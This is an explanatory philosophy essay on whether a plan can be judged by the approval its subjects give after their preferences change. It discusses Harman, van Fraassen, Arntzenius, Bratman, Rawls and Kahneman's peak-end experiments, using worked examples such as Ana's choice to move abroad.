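# Judging plans by future approval when preferences change over time

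## What it means to judge a plan by later approval

Judging a plan by later approval means asking whether the people it concerns would approve of it once they have lived with its results. If they would, the plan is good, or at least justified, by this standard. Most people sometimes use the standard without naming it. Parents who keep a reluctant child at the piano expect thanks ten years later, and a council that closes a high street to cars may carry on through protests because it expects residents to like the street once the traffic has gone. The standard interests philosophers and economists because a plan can change the people who will judge it. In the blog essay *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew finds this difficulty in private choices such as whether to adopt a child, in deciding how governments may intervene in our lives, and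 in whole societies' efforts to shape the far future.

*Present approval* is the judgement that the people concerned make of a plan before anyone carries it out. *Later approval* is the judgement they make after living with its results. Approving of a plan can mean being content with its results or preferring it to the alternatives. A woman can be content with her job, for example, and still wish she had taken the other one. The comparative sense is the useful one for choosing between plans. In this sense, someone who approves of a plan afterwards ranks it above what she could have had instead.

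Approving of a plan is also different from benefiting from it. People stand by sacrifices of money or health that they made for a cause or another person. *Decisions about Decisions*, a book on practical reason in ordinary life, proposes that people facing a choice that will change their preferences should set those preferences aside and ask which option would make their lives better. They then have to decide what makes a life better, whereas people who rely on later approval leave that judgement to their future selves, who will have lived with the choice.

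### Two everyday cases

Suppose a woman has promised to send off a report on Monday morning. On Sunday evening she would much rather watch a film, and if asked, she would reject the plan of finishing the report. She finishes it anyway, and by Monday lunchtime she is glad she did. Her gladness deserves more weight than her reluctance on Sunday because she now knows that the work took two hours, not the five she had dreaded, and she still cares about the same things, including her promise and her free time.

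What she wanted on Sunday also conflicted with her judgement at other times. If asked on Wednesday, she would probably have said that of course she should finish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives a simple version of this pattern, in which a person would take one apple today over two tomorrow, yet would rather have two apples in 51 days than one in 50. She preferred the film on Sunday because it was near. On Monday she is biased too, since the effort is behind her, but on Wednesday it was still ahead of her and she would probably have given the same answer.

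The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had heard of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had turned into the "boring type" once they had them. She tells his story in a note to *Big Decisions* (2006), an essay on the limits of decision theory. Eventually he had a child, became as boring as his friends, and was happy. Before the child came, he did not want to want what his friends wanted. Philosophers call this a second-order preference, meaning a preference about which preferences to have. Afterwards he wanted those things and seems to have approved of wanting them. Ullmann-Margalit leaves open whether he chose rightly and asks who is putting that question, who is answering it, and on whose behalf.

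Ullmann-Margalit heard the story second-hand, and it proves nothing about fathers in general. As she tells it, the man correctly foresaw how his character would change, so we lack the reason we had for trusting the woman with the report on Monday. He gave his approval after becoming the person he had been trying not to become.

### Rankings, numbers and changes of mind

Describing preferences as decision theorists do helps to say exactly what separates the two cases. They begin with comparisons of the form "she prefers X to Y". If a person can compare every pair of options, and her comparisons never run in a circle, she has a ranking. Numbers can usually represent this ranking, with higher numbers for the options she ranks higher. Economists call these numbers utilities. The word once meant an amount of pleasure, but in modern use utilities represent only what the person prefers.

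How much the numbers mean depends on the scale. On an ordinal scale only the order counts, so scores of 6 and 4 carry the same information as scores of 100 and 1. On an interval scale the sizes of the gaps also count, as they do on a thermometer, where the difference between 41 and 43 degrees is the same as the difference between 27 and 29. Theorists since Frank Ramsey, including John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, have built such scales from preferences between gambles. If the worst outcome is set at 0 and the best at 10, a person who scores an option 6 finds it exactly as good as a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 40 per cent chance of the worst, because 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

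A ranking can change because of a change in beliefs, tastes or values, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Its example of a change in belief involves a person who prefers fluoride toothpaste only because she thinks fluoride prevents cavities. Suppose a shopper scores fluoride toothpaste 8 if it works and 3 if it does not, and scores her usual brand 5. While she gives fluoride a 20 per cent chance of working, the fluoride toothpaste is worth 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4 to her, so she stays with her usual brand. If a dentist then convinces her that fluoride works, the fluoride toothpaste is worth 8 to her and she switches.

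Her choice has changed, but her scores for the possible outcomes have not moved. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey turned this observation into a model in 1977. In it a person has a fixed value for every complete way the world might be, and the value of an option is the average of those values, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is if she takes the option. When she becomes certain of some fact A, only the probabilities change, and the result is

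U_A(X) = U(A and X).

The value the shopper gives to option X after learning A is the value she gave beforehand to having X in a world where A is true. She preferred cavity-preventing toothpaste all along, and if she had known on the earlier day what she knew on the later one, she would have made the later choice then. If her two choices disagree, the later one reflects the same preferences with better information, so it is the one to follow.

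A change of taste is different. Someone may tire of her favourite mustard and come to prefer another brand without learning anything new about either. A change of basic value affects the goals by which a person ranks much else in her life. Pettigrew gives the example of somebody who in youth valued a life of action above the life of the mind and now ranks them the other way round. In both cases, the person scores the outcomes themselves differently. More facts would not have changed her earlier view, and when her earlier and later judgements conflict, we cannot choose the later one simply because it is better informed. The term *preference change* is best kept for changes in what a person ranks higher that are not merely changes in what she believes about the facts. Philosophers often use it more loosely, to include cases like the toothpaste one.

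Some economists have doubted that preferences often change in this strict sense. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that addiction, habit and fashion, which look like changes of taste, are compatible with stable preferences and changing information, or more precisely changing prices and incomes. The encyclopedia entry counters that bodily changes accompany changes in behaviour, as when blood sugar affects eating, and that people ordinarily grow out of childhood pleasures. It adds that self-restraint makes little sense unless people can really alter what moves them. These are good reasons to think that preferences do change, but they don't settle every case. The reluctant father may have acquired new values. He may also have learned that a life that looks dull from outside is pleasant to live, which would make him more like the shopper, and the anecdote gives too little detail to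 tell.

It also matters whether the change in preferences depends on the choice. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew separates value changes that result from a person's own decisions, such as becoming a parent or moving to a new country, from those caused by forces beyond her control, such as a shift in political views with age. An example on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, is of the second kind. Someone who loves Disney World can buy a year's pass that becomes valid only when he turns 80, by which age he expects to care much less for the place. His taste will fade whether or not he buys the pass, so he has only one later opinion to consult, though it differs from his present opinion of what the pass is worth.

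### Ana's choice

Ana can stay where she lives or move abroad. On a scale of 0 to 10, she now scores staying 6 and moving 4. If she stays, her scores will not change. If she moves, she will come to score staying 2 and moving 9.

| When Ana scores the options | Staying | Moving |
|---|---|---|
| Now, before choosing | 6 | 4 |
| Later, if she stays | 6 | 4 |
| Later, if she moves | 2 | 9 |

Ana should stay if the plans are judged by her present approval, since 6 is more than 4. Judging them by later approval doesn't settle the choice, because she would approve of either plan afterwards. If she stays, she will still rate staying higher, by 6 to 4. If she moves, she will rate moving higher, by 9 to 2. Both plans therefore count as good if a plan is good whenever the person would later approve of it.

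The 9 in the bottom row is larger than the 6 above it, and a lead of seven points is larger than a lead of two, but neither difference breaks the tie, because the ranking within each row gives no ground for comparing one row with another. The gambles don't provide one either. They show that the Ana who has moved would find life abroad as good as a 90 per cent chance of whatever she then counts as the best outcome, but what she counts as best may also have changed. Any method of weighing her earlier self against her later one has to add the assumption that a point is worth the same to both. The example also simplifies Ana's problem by letting her know all six numbers in advance.

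The figures are made up, but psychologists have found that migration can shift people's values. In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues followed new police recruits, psychology and business students, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In all three studies, people's values already suited the new setting early on, which suggests that people tend to choose a life that fits their values. But the researchers took their first measurements shortly after the change had begun, so some of that early fit could reflect quick adjustment. Further shifts towards the values of the new setting were more evident when more of a person's life had changed, so they showed most among the migrants, who had a new language and culture as well as new work, homes and company.

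These results make Ana look a little unusual. Many people who emigrate probably lean towards the new country's values before they leave, whereas she starts out preferring to stay. Bardi and colleagues also measured broad values, such as conformity or independence of thought, and a shift in those is less than a complete reversal in how a person ranks staying and going. Her scores are best treated as a possible case, with the contrast made stark so that the difficulty is easy to see.

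Three things make later approval hard to use as a standard. Preference change means that the person who judges a plan afterwards may care about different things from the person who chose it. Manipulation occurs when somebody, such as an employer who wants Ana abroad, favours a plan because it will change her preferences to suit him. Path dependence means that the final judgement depends on which option, or which order of steps, a person took, so there is no single later Ana whose opinion she could try to guess before she decides.

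## What later approval is supposed to show

Parents who keep a reluctant child at the piano often tell her that she will thank them one day. They might mean that playing well is worth the trouble and that her thanks will be a sign of it. They might mean that her gladness will make the lessons worthwhile, so that the lessons would be a waste if she never became glad of them. Or they might be defending their right to overrule her, and expect her thanks to show that they did her no wrong.

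People treat later approval as evidence that a plan is good, as what makes it good, or as what makes it permissible. Someone can accept one of these claims and deny another. A concert pianist may agree that her childhood lessons were good for her and still think it was wrong to lock her in a room with a piano when she was six.

### Evidence that a plan is good

John Stuart Mill proposed the best-known test of this kind in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He holds that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, apart from any feeling that they morally ought to prefer it. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other, even knowing that it brings more discontent, Mill calls it higher in quality. Where these judges disagree, he accepts the majority's view. He compares this to judging which of two pains is sharper,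 which only people who have felt both can do. On the most natural reading, the judges' preference shows which pleasure is better but does not make it better.

Somebody who has lived with a plan has had only part of the experience that Mill requires. If Ana moves abroad, she will know life in both countries, but if she stays, she will know only one, so the Ana who moved is the better judge by Mill's test. But she won't have lived the years at home that she gave up, and she may have changed too much to judge them. Mill noticed that some people who pursue higher pleasures in youth later sink into idleness, apparently preferring it after trying both. He replied that they had already lost the capacity for higher pleasures, which dies easily without use. His judges must therefore still be able to enjoy both pleasures when they choose between them, and an Ana who could no longer enjoy her old town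 would not qualify, however well she remembered it. This reply can be abused, because anybody who dislikes a verdict can claim that the judges have lost a capacity, so the claim needs evidence other than the verdict itself.

John Dewey, in *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), contrasted what satisfies with what is satisfactory. Saying that something satisfies reports how someone responds to it, while calling it satisfactory is a judgment that it will do, which involves claims about its causes and consequences and can be mistaken. A resident who says she likes her high street without cars is reporting a satisfaction. Whether the scheme is satisfactory also depends on where the traffic went, whether the shops can survive, and why she likes the street. For Dewey, her liking it is a reason to look into these questions but doesn't settle them.

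### What makes a plan good

Other philosophers hold that value depends on attitudes. On a desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, for example, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Someone with this view may say that the piano lessons were good simply because the adult pianist approves of them.

One objection is that this is circular. Suppose the pianist, at thirty, asks herself whether the lessons were good. If her approval is what makes them good, she is only asking whether she approves, and she can't answer that by checking whether they were good. If instead she approves because she sees that they were good, they must have been good before she approved. Socrates raises the same difficulty in Plato's *Euthyphro* when he asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or it is pious because they love it.

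Someone who thinks value depends on attitudes can reply that the pianist considers the lessons and what came of them, such as the lost afternoons, the pleasure of playing with friends, and the teacher who shouted. She can weigh all this without asking whether the lessons had the further property of being good. Similarly, a listener responds to a joke's wording and timing without first checking whether it is amusing, and we can still say that what is amusing depends on what amuses people.

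I think this reply succeeds if approval is an attitude such as preferring or being glad. If approval is instead the belief that the plan was good, the account is circular again, because the judge must decide whether the plan was good before her approval can settle that question. The reply also makes it hard to say that her approval is mistaken, even when she approves only because someone has lied to her. Full-information theories are meant to allow for such mistakes by counting only the approval she would give if she knew the facts. Whatever conditions a theory adds, it must describe them without using the notion of a good plan, so it cannot define a qualified judge as one who recognises good plans.

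Even if Ana's approval in ten years will make the move good for her then, it may not give her a reason to move now. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring* sets out the main positions on whether future reasons have authority in the present. Objectivists typically hold that a fact that will be a reason later is already a reason. Subjectivists derive reasons from desires. Some count only present desires, while others think rationality requires future reasons to carry over to the present. Ana's case is difficult even for subjectivists who accept this requirement, because which future reasons she will have depends on what she does.

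### What makes a plan permissible

A plan can be good for someone and still wrong to impose on her. A surgeon who operates on a patient against her will may save her life and still wrong her. When he says she will be grateful, he is substituting her future gratitude for the consent he lacks.

Later gratitude is a poor substitute for consent, which matters partly because a person can refuse while refusal still makes a difference. Her thanks may mean only that she forgives the person who acted, and people forgive real wrongs. For choices that mainly affect the chooser, the more modest claim is that an option she will be glad to have taken is at least reasonable, even if another would be equally reasonable.

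### Four arguments from being glad later

Elizabeth Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) examines the step from "if I do this, I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do this". She uses "glad" to mean preferring what happened to the alternative, all things considered.

Harman's Paper Argument is close to the case of the woman with the Monday report. Harman was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should.

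In the Deafness Argument, doctors offer a cochlear implant to the parents of a deaf baby, Stevie. The implant would let him understand speech and learn to speak, though he would never hear as well as most people. The parents have deaf friends whose deafness has greatly shaped their characters and friendships, and who do not wish they had been able to hear. The parents expect that without the implant Stevie will become a happy deaf adult, that they will love him as he is, and that they will be glad they refused. They conclude that they should refuse.

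In the Teenage Mother Argument, a fourteen-year-old girl is considering having a child. She knows that having one now would damage her education and that she would be a better mother later. She also knows that she would love the child and would not wish she had waited, so she concludes that she should conceive now. In the Army Argument, someone is considering joining the reserves in peacetime. She now likes her habit of challenging authority and doesn't mind being lazy. Army life would make her tougher and more respectful, and make her value those traits, so she concludes that she should join.

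Harman thinks that the Paper Argument is good reasoning and that the Deafness and Teenage Mother Arguments are bad. She admits that the Army Argument looks respectable but rejects it too. These judgments raise the question of how one form of argument can be good in the first case and bad in the others.

Sometimes it is easy to explain why later approval is mistaken. A drug might make someone delighted with choices that are ruining her, or false evidence might persuade an explorer that a worthless expedition was a success. Harman sets these cases aside because the gladness is unreasonable or rests on misleading evidence, but neither is true of the mother who loves her child.

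Another objection is that the girl, like Ana, would be glad of either choice. If she waits and has a son, Tommy, in her twenties, she will love him and be glad she waited, so the same form of argument would prove both that she should conceive now and that she should not. Harman agrees that the argument must be flawed, but the contradiction does not show where. It also does not refute the weaker argument that each choice is reasonable because she would be glad of it. Harman rejects this argument too, because the girl's life would go so much better if she waited that conceiving now would be unreasonable.

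### Reflection for Desires

Harman suggests that people find these arguments tempting because they accept a principle that she calls *Reflection for Desires*. It applies to any statement p, such as "I worked on my paper", when a person reasonably believes two things:

1. At some future time she will reasonably prefer that p be true.
2. At that time she will be in no worse a position than now, either to know the facts or to evaluate them.

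If she reasonably believes both, then by the principle she should already prefer that p be true. Suppose she has decided to work on the paper and foresees that she will reasonably prefer having done so. By the principle, she should prefer it now, and so she should do it. But she could not predict the later preference if she had not already decided, so the principle can support only a choice she has already made.

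Harman modelled it on a principle about belief that Bas van Fraassen put forward in 1984. Van Fraassen's Reflection principle concerns a person's credence in a claim, meaning her degree of confidence in it as a number between 0 and 1. If P₀ stands for her credences now and P₁ for her credences later, the principle is

P₀(H | P₁(H) = n) = n.

A person should have credence n in H now, on the supposition that she will later have credence n in H. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Brian Hedden illustrates this principle's appeal with an envelope containing your blood test results. If you learn that you will be optimistic about your health once you open it, whatever the results are, you should be optimistic already.

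Van Fraassen defended the principle with an argument about bets. Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that tomorrow she will be 65 per cent confident of rain on Saturday. If she assumes that she will be, she is 75 per cent confident of rain today, so she breaks the principle. A bookmaker offers her the first two bets in this table today, and the third tomorrow if her confidence is then 65 per cent. The amounts are Hedden's, in dollars.

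| | 65 per cent confident tomorrow, and it rains | 65 per cent confident tomorrow, and it stays dry | Some other confidence tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | +25 | −75 | 0 |
| Second bet | +5 | +5 | −5 |
| Third bet | −35 | +65 | not offered |
| Total | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Each bet is exactly fair by her credences at the time. The third is worth 0.65 × (−35) + 0.35 × 65 = 0 to her tomorrow. The bookmaker adds a cent today to tempt her, and another tomorrow if he offers the third bet. She accepts and loses about five dollars whatever the weather.

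Even so, the principle needs exceptions. A man who expects to overrate his driving after drinking should not overrate it now. A woman eating cereal should not doubt that she is eating it just because she will have forgotten today's breakfast in ten years. Hedden considers a modified version with exceptions for people who expect to be irrational or to have lost evidence. The second condition in Harman's principle has a similar purpose.

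### Why reasonable gladness may come too late

According to Harman, the analogy between beliefs and preferences fails. Beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter does not change between today and tomorrow, so it makes sense to treat a better-informed future self as an expert. Reasonable preferences need not always aim at what is best, because they also depend on whom we love, and that changes.

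Twenty years on, the girl can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child just as much. She still prefers the history that contains the child she has. This preference involves no misjudgement, and Harman finds it entirely reasonable. But at fourteen she had no child to love, so she had no such reason to prefer conceiving. She could have foreseen her reasonable later preference, yet it gave her no reason to act on it at fourteen, so the case is a counterexample to Reflection for Desires.

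Harman treats Stevie's parents in the same way. They will come to love a particular deaf man of twenty and will then reasonably prefer that he be as he is, but they do not yet love that man when they are deciding about a baby. She applies the point to a public argument against implants. Deaf adults reason that everyone should share their gladness about their own lives, that everyone should therefore have preferred this outcome when these adults were babies, and that the same holds for every deaf baby now. Harman thinks the second step fails because the adult's character justifies the preference, and that character did not yet exist when the adult was a baby.

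Other philosophers explain such preferences differently, according to the abstracts in PhilArchive's *Citations of "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning*. Kieran Setiya argues that people should often affirm an ill-advised decision to have a child once the child exists, and that the child's existence explains this even without love. Camil Golub appeals to attachments and biographical identity to explain why we often don't wish for better lives than our own. If Setiya is right, a stranger might also have reason to be glad of the girl's decision. But that reason would arise only once the child existed, so she could not have relied on it beforehand.

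Many people reject Harman's assumption that it is worse to be deaf than to hear. She says that the value of deaf culture does not outweigh the ways deafness limits a life, and she acknowledges that this is controversial. Elizabeth Barnes, in *The Minority Body* (2016), argues that physical disability makes a person different but does not by itself make them worse off. Harman denies that parents should remove every trait that will burden their child. She says they should not change a child's race or sexual orientation even if they could, and calls it a hard question why deafness is different.

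The dispute affects some of Harman's conclusions more than others. The case of the teenage mother is enough to refute Reflection for Desires, since hardly anyone thinks that a girl of fourteen should conceive because she will be glad of it. But Harman also claims that we can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way we should care about. The teenage mother's case can't establish this, because her decision was better for the child, who would not otherwise have existed. Harman's further claim therefore rests on the Deafness Argument, which gives readers no reason to accept it if they think that deafness is no worse than hearing.

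### What defeats the inference

Harman does not conclude that people should ignore their future gladness. In the Paper Argument, things really will go better if she works. That fact explains why she will be glad, and it also explains why she should work, so her gladness is a good sign of what she should do. Harman thinks this is typical. Future gladness gives a reason to believe that an action is right, and other facts can defeat that reason. Her partial list of defeaters is that the gladness

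- would be unreasonable;
- would come from misleading evidence;
- would come from love for someone or attachment to them;
- would come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

The mother's love for her child defeats the Teenage Mother Argument. The Deafness Argument involves both kinds of attachment, since the parents will love their son as he is and the son will not identify with the hearing man he might have been. The Army Argument fails because the soldier will see her old self as someone else. A defeater counts against a person's reasoning only if it is obvious enough to her. Harman says that if she doesn't know about it, she has reasoned well but been unlucky.

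Showing that an argument fails does not show that its conclusion is false. The girl should wait because of what early motherhood would do to her life, and her future love for her child does not count against that reason. The recruit has no comparable reason not to join. Nothing Harman says rules out that joining the reserves is an excellent idea, but the recruit can't learn this by predicting that army life will make her approve of it.

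Harman treats being glad later only as evidence that an action is right. She notes that a desire-satisfaction theorist would say it makes the action right.

### Regret, orange juice and better-informed friends

Frank Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposed a principle for desires that looks even more like van Fraassen's. He took its motto from Edith Piaf's song and held that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. His principle of *Desire Reflection* is

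Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X)).

Here Des₁(X) is how desirable she finds X now, and the right-hand side is the average of the values she might give X later, weighted by how likely she now thinks each one is. The shopper satisfies the equation because the 4 she gives the fluoride toothpaste today is the weighted average of the 8 and the 3 she might give it once she learns whether fluoride works.

Someone can follow the principle while preferring bananas today and knowing that she will prefer oranges tomorrow. But she breaks it if she now prefers a banana for tomorrow's lunch, knowing that tomorrow she will prefer an orange.

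Arntzenius illustrates the risk to such a person with a customer who gets orange juice every morning. Today she would pay ten cents to change her order for the day after tomorrow to coffee. She knows that tomorrow she will pay ten cents to change it back. She ends up with her usual orange juice and is twenty cents poorer. Arntzenius concedes that she could foresee this and refuse the first trade, but he still finds the pattern deeply worrying.

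Ana breaks Desire Reflection if she is certain to move, because she now ranks staying above moving and knows that she will later reverse that ranking. Rescaling her scores doesn't help, since every permitted conversion keeps their order. Yet she can move without expecting any regret. The equation is therefore stricter than the motto, since it forbids her not only to make decisions that she will regret but also to keep a preference that she expects to lose. Harman observes that her own examples do not count against a ban on foreseeable regret, since neither the young mother nor Stevie's parents will regret what they did.

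For his purposes, Arntzenius needs only *Weak Desire Reflection*, which forbids a person to break the equation merely by learning something. He asks you to imagine a friend who shares your goals and initial beliefs but has since learned more. The friend is not allowed to share the information, but he can advise you what to do. Surely you should follow his advice, and a future self who differs from you only in what she has learned is in the same position as the friend. *Desire Reflection*, a note on Arntzenius's principle, sketches a proof with van Fraassen's principle as its premise. Suppose you know that new evidence will lead you, rationally, to value an option at exactly x. Then every piece of evidence you might receive supports the value x, so the option is already worth x to you.

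Neither argument applies to the teenage mother, who gains someone to love as well as information. Harman suggests that once the general principle for desires fails, we have no reason to believe it in the remaining cases. But the argument about the better-informed friend does give us a reason to believe it in cases like the shopper's, where only the information changes.

### Why listen to yourself in particular?

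Hedden asks why it should matter that the future judge is you. He holds that what you should believe at a given time does not depend directly on what you believe at other times, and that your past and future beliefs play the same role in your reasoning as other people's beliefs.

He argues for this with the example of a machine that scans and destroys a woman's body in New York and builds exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as both copies, one of them or neither. Suppose that before she steps in, somebody tells her what each copy will think about quantum mechanics. To decide how far to trust their opinions, she needs to know what evidence they will have, but not whether either of them will be her. In the same way, people defer to a weather forecaster because he knows more than they do.

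Hedden is also not persuaded by the argument about bets. Two people with different opinions can each accept bets that together guarantee a loss, and nobody calls either of them irrational. He sees no reason to judge a woman's Monday and Tuesday selves more harshly.

*Time-Slice Rationality* deals only with belief. In *Reasons without Humans*, a review of Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons*, James Lenman (2017) reports that the book also rejects deference to one's future preferences. Hedden instead holds that only one set of preferences over complete ways the world might be is rational given a person's total evidence. If so, two Anas with the same evidence can't rationally rank these possibilities differently. Hedden also seems committed to criticising the teenage mother, who prefers a history she admits is worse, whereas Harman finds her entirely reasonable.

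Lenman objects that real people do not have preferences over complete worlds, which are too large to think about. Hedden tells us to defer to experts who are perfectly rational and have strictly more evidence than we do, and Lenman points out that no such experts exist. He also finds Hedden's argument for a single rational set of preferences far too quick. These are serious objections to the theory Hedden offers in place of deference. They weaken his point about the machine less, because it requires only that a later judge earn our trust through her knowledge. Ana's future self will know a great deal about life abroad, but people who emigrated years ago already do, and Ana can ask them today.

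### What each use requires of the judge

Later approval is evidence that a plan was good only if the person judging it knows how the plan turned out and has some idea of the alternatives. Her approval must also depend on the plan's merits, so that she would probably have disapproved of a bad plan. The woman with the Monday report meets this last condition, because she would have been annoyed to lose her evening to pointless work. The teenage mother doesn't, because she would be glad to have her child even if conceiving had been a serious mistake.

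If approval itself makes a plan good, the judge has no independent value to detect, though she can still be wrong about the facts. The theory must specify whose approval counts, when, and under what conditions. In Ana's case, it must also specify which of two possible later judges has authority.

A person's later approval can make a plan permissible only if she has standing, meaning that the plan burdened or overruled her and she is free to complain. A neighbour's admiration for the pianist's parents does not excuse what they did, and neither do the thanks of a daughter who still depends on them for money. Even if the daughter is independent and sincerely grateful, her approval comes years after the lessons, so the parents still have to explain what entitled them to go ahead when she was saying no.

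## Choosing which later judgement counts

A girl hates her piano lessons at eight, and her parents tell her that she will thank them later. Whether they are right depends on when she is asked. She may enjoy playing for her friends at sixteen, wish at forty that she had spent those afternoons outdoors, and be glad of the lessons again at fifty, when her own son wants to learn. Whether they are right also depends on what counts as thanks, since she can remember the lessons fondly and still judge that swimming would have done her more good. Her answer might also change if she knew more about what her childhood would have been like without the lessons.

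### During the plan, at its end, or at every moment

In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), the philosopher Michael Bratman describes someone who likes to work after dinner and so has a rule of drinking only one glass of wine. Before and after the meal, he ranks one glass above two. When offered a second glass, he briefly ranks two above one, just this once, and must decide whether to keep to his rule.

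It is hard to see how the diner could rationally keep to his plan to refuse a second glass, because he would be acting against his own ranking at the time. Bratman thinks that plans deserve some presumption in their favour, since people who constantly reopened their plans could not organise their lives. But he thinks a clear ranking against the plan normally overrides this presumption, and that ignoring such a ranking would be a kind of worship of one's own policies. The diner's case is unusual because he knows that he would regret the second glass and would be glad to have refused it. People who make plans usually identify with how they will see things later, so the diner has grounds for discounting a ranking that will change before the evening is over.

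Bratman introduced this *no-regret condition* in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*. As Holton (2009) states it in *Strength of Will*, a set of lecture notes, a resolution meets the condition if two things are true:

1. If the person sticks to it, she will be glad at the plan's end.
2. If she fails to stick to it, she will regret this at the plan's end.

Bratman wanted the condition to separate ordinary temptation from a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you ill for a day or two. He pays in the morning and doesn't care whether you go on to drink it. By noon you would have nothing to gain by drinking, so you would regret drinking and would not regret refusing.

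The table also includes a case from Holton and the case of Ana, who would be glad of either choice. In Holton's case, Yuri loves both Tonia and Lara and vows lasting commitment to whichever one he is with. Everyone involved agrees that he should settle on one of them, but he is contented by nature and would not regret either choice.

| Resolution | After sticking to it | After abandoning it | Condition |
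|---|---|---|---|
| To drink one glass of wine | Glad | Regret | Met |
| To drink the toxin | Regret | No regret | Not met |
| Yuri's, to commit himself to Tonia | Glad | No regret | Not met |
| Ana's, to move abroad | Glad | No regret | Not met |
| Ana's, to stay at home | Glad | No regret | Not met |

Yuri has good reason to persist in one commitment, so the condition is too strict as a general test of when to keep a resolution. It also gives Ana no guidance, because her later view depends on where she lives, whereas the diner will hold the same view of the wine tomorrow whether or not he drinks it.

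Edward Hinchman argues that the condition is also too lenient. In *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010), he changes Kavka's story so that you have an important lecture to prepare before noon, and thinking again about the toxin would be worse for you than the illness. You would then be glad to have followed through without thinking, and you would regret having reopened the question. Both clauses hold, but Hinchman argues that you still could not form the intention, because you see no reason to drink the toxin. You would be glad of the time you had saved, which has nothing to do with why you formed the intention. He proposes asking whether you will regret having trusted the self who made the plan, a feeling he calls "trust-regret" in *What on Earth Was I Thinking* (2017). The example gives anyone who relies on later gladness a reason to check that it relates to the plan's purpose.

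*A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017) offers a reason why the end of the plan should matter more than any other time. Bratman argues that a person who governs her own life acts "together" with herself at other times, much as several people act together on a shared project. Her plans usually include reflecting on the act afterwards. The diner's plan to resist temptation includes looking back on the evening, so if he drinks the second glass, he fails to act together with himself as he was before dinner and as he will be after it.

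This works well for a dinner, but piano lessons have no obvious end, and people's regrets change long after a plan is over. In *Repenting Hyperopia*, Keinan and Kivetz found that people regret choosing work over pleasure more as the choice recedes into the past. Experiments in *Remedying Hyperopia* connected this pattern to real purchases, with short-term regret pushing shoppers towards necessities and long-term regret pushing them towards indulgences.

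The woman who finished her report on Sunday evening was glad on Monday, but in twenty years she may wish she had seen more films. She could be right both times, because on Monday she was judging one evening's work and later she will be judging a habit of working on hundreds of Sundays. White (2017), in *Revelatory Regret and the Standpoint of the Agent*, describes a similar reversal in someone who stays late at work to finish an article. The decision looks wise when it wins her a fellowship and foolish once she sees that she has neglected people she cared about. White suggests that such changes may be a strength of regret, because different circumstances draw a person's attention to different things she values.

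John Rawls counts a person's judgement at every time rather than choosing a single moment. Under his principle of responsibility to self in *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999), a person should adjust the claims of her selves at different times so that each can affirm the plan she has been following and none has grounds to complain about what another did. Kant International's *Rawls and Practical Reason* (2012) traces this to the broader rule that a rational person acts so that he "need never blame himself no matter how his plans finally work out".

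A person can be disappointed by how a plan turned out without blaming herself for choosing it. Suppose a woman opens a café after careful research, and a flood ruins it. She may be miserable, but if the risk was reasonable, she has no reason to blame herself. Rawls's principle also allows hardship, provided she can accept it at the time because of the good she expects.

Changing preferences make the principle harder to apply. If affirming a plan means ranking it above the alternatives, Ana can affirm staying throughout if she stays, but she can affirm moving only after she has moved. A rule that all her selves must agree therefore lets her present self veto any change she does not yet want, and the same rule would have kept Ullmann-Margalit's reluctant father childless.

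Rawls also advises people to keep their options open where they can, so Ana might try six months abroad. The trial would be useful, but it might begin to change her. She could instead borrow an idea from Rawls's political theory, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing what they value. Piper explains that each of them should have no cause to regret the choice, whatever her values turn out to be. Ana could prefer steps that would serve her in either life, such as saving money or learning the language, but she must still choose where to live.

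### Experience, memory and judgement

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished *experienced utility*, the pleasure or pain a person feels from moment to moment, from *remembered utility*, the value she gives the whole episode afterwards. Two sets of experiments show how much the two can differ.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues asked 32 people to hold one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water gradually warmed to 15 °C. For most of them, the extra 30 seconds still hurt, but distinctly less. When asked later which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

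Kahneman and colleagues explain this by the weight that people give to the worst and final moments. Suppose someone's pain stays at 8 out of 10 for the 60 seconds of the short trial. In the long trial, it stays at 8 for 60 seconds and then falls steadily to 5 over another 30. Multiplying pain by time gives 8 × 60 = 480 for the short trial and 480 + 6.5 × 30 = 675 for the long one. But if she remembers each trial as the average of its worst and last moments, she will remember the long trial as less painful even though it contained more pain, because its average is (8 + 5) ÷ 2 = 6.5 and the short trial's is (8 + 8) ÷ 2 = 8.

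Medical patients show the same tendency. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, studied 154 people having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The patients rated their pain every minute from 0 to 10. The examinations lasted 4 to 69 minutes, but their length made little difference to how much total pain patients reported afterwards. Those reports were closely related to the worst pain and the pain of the last three minutes.

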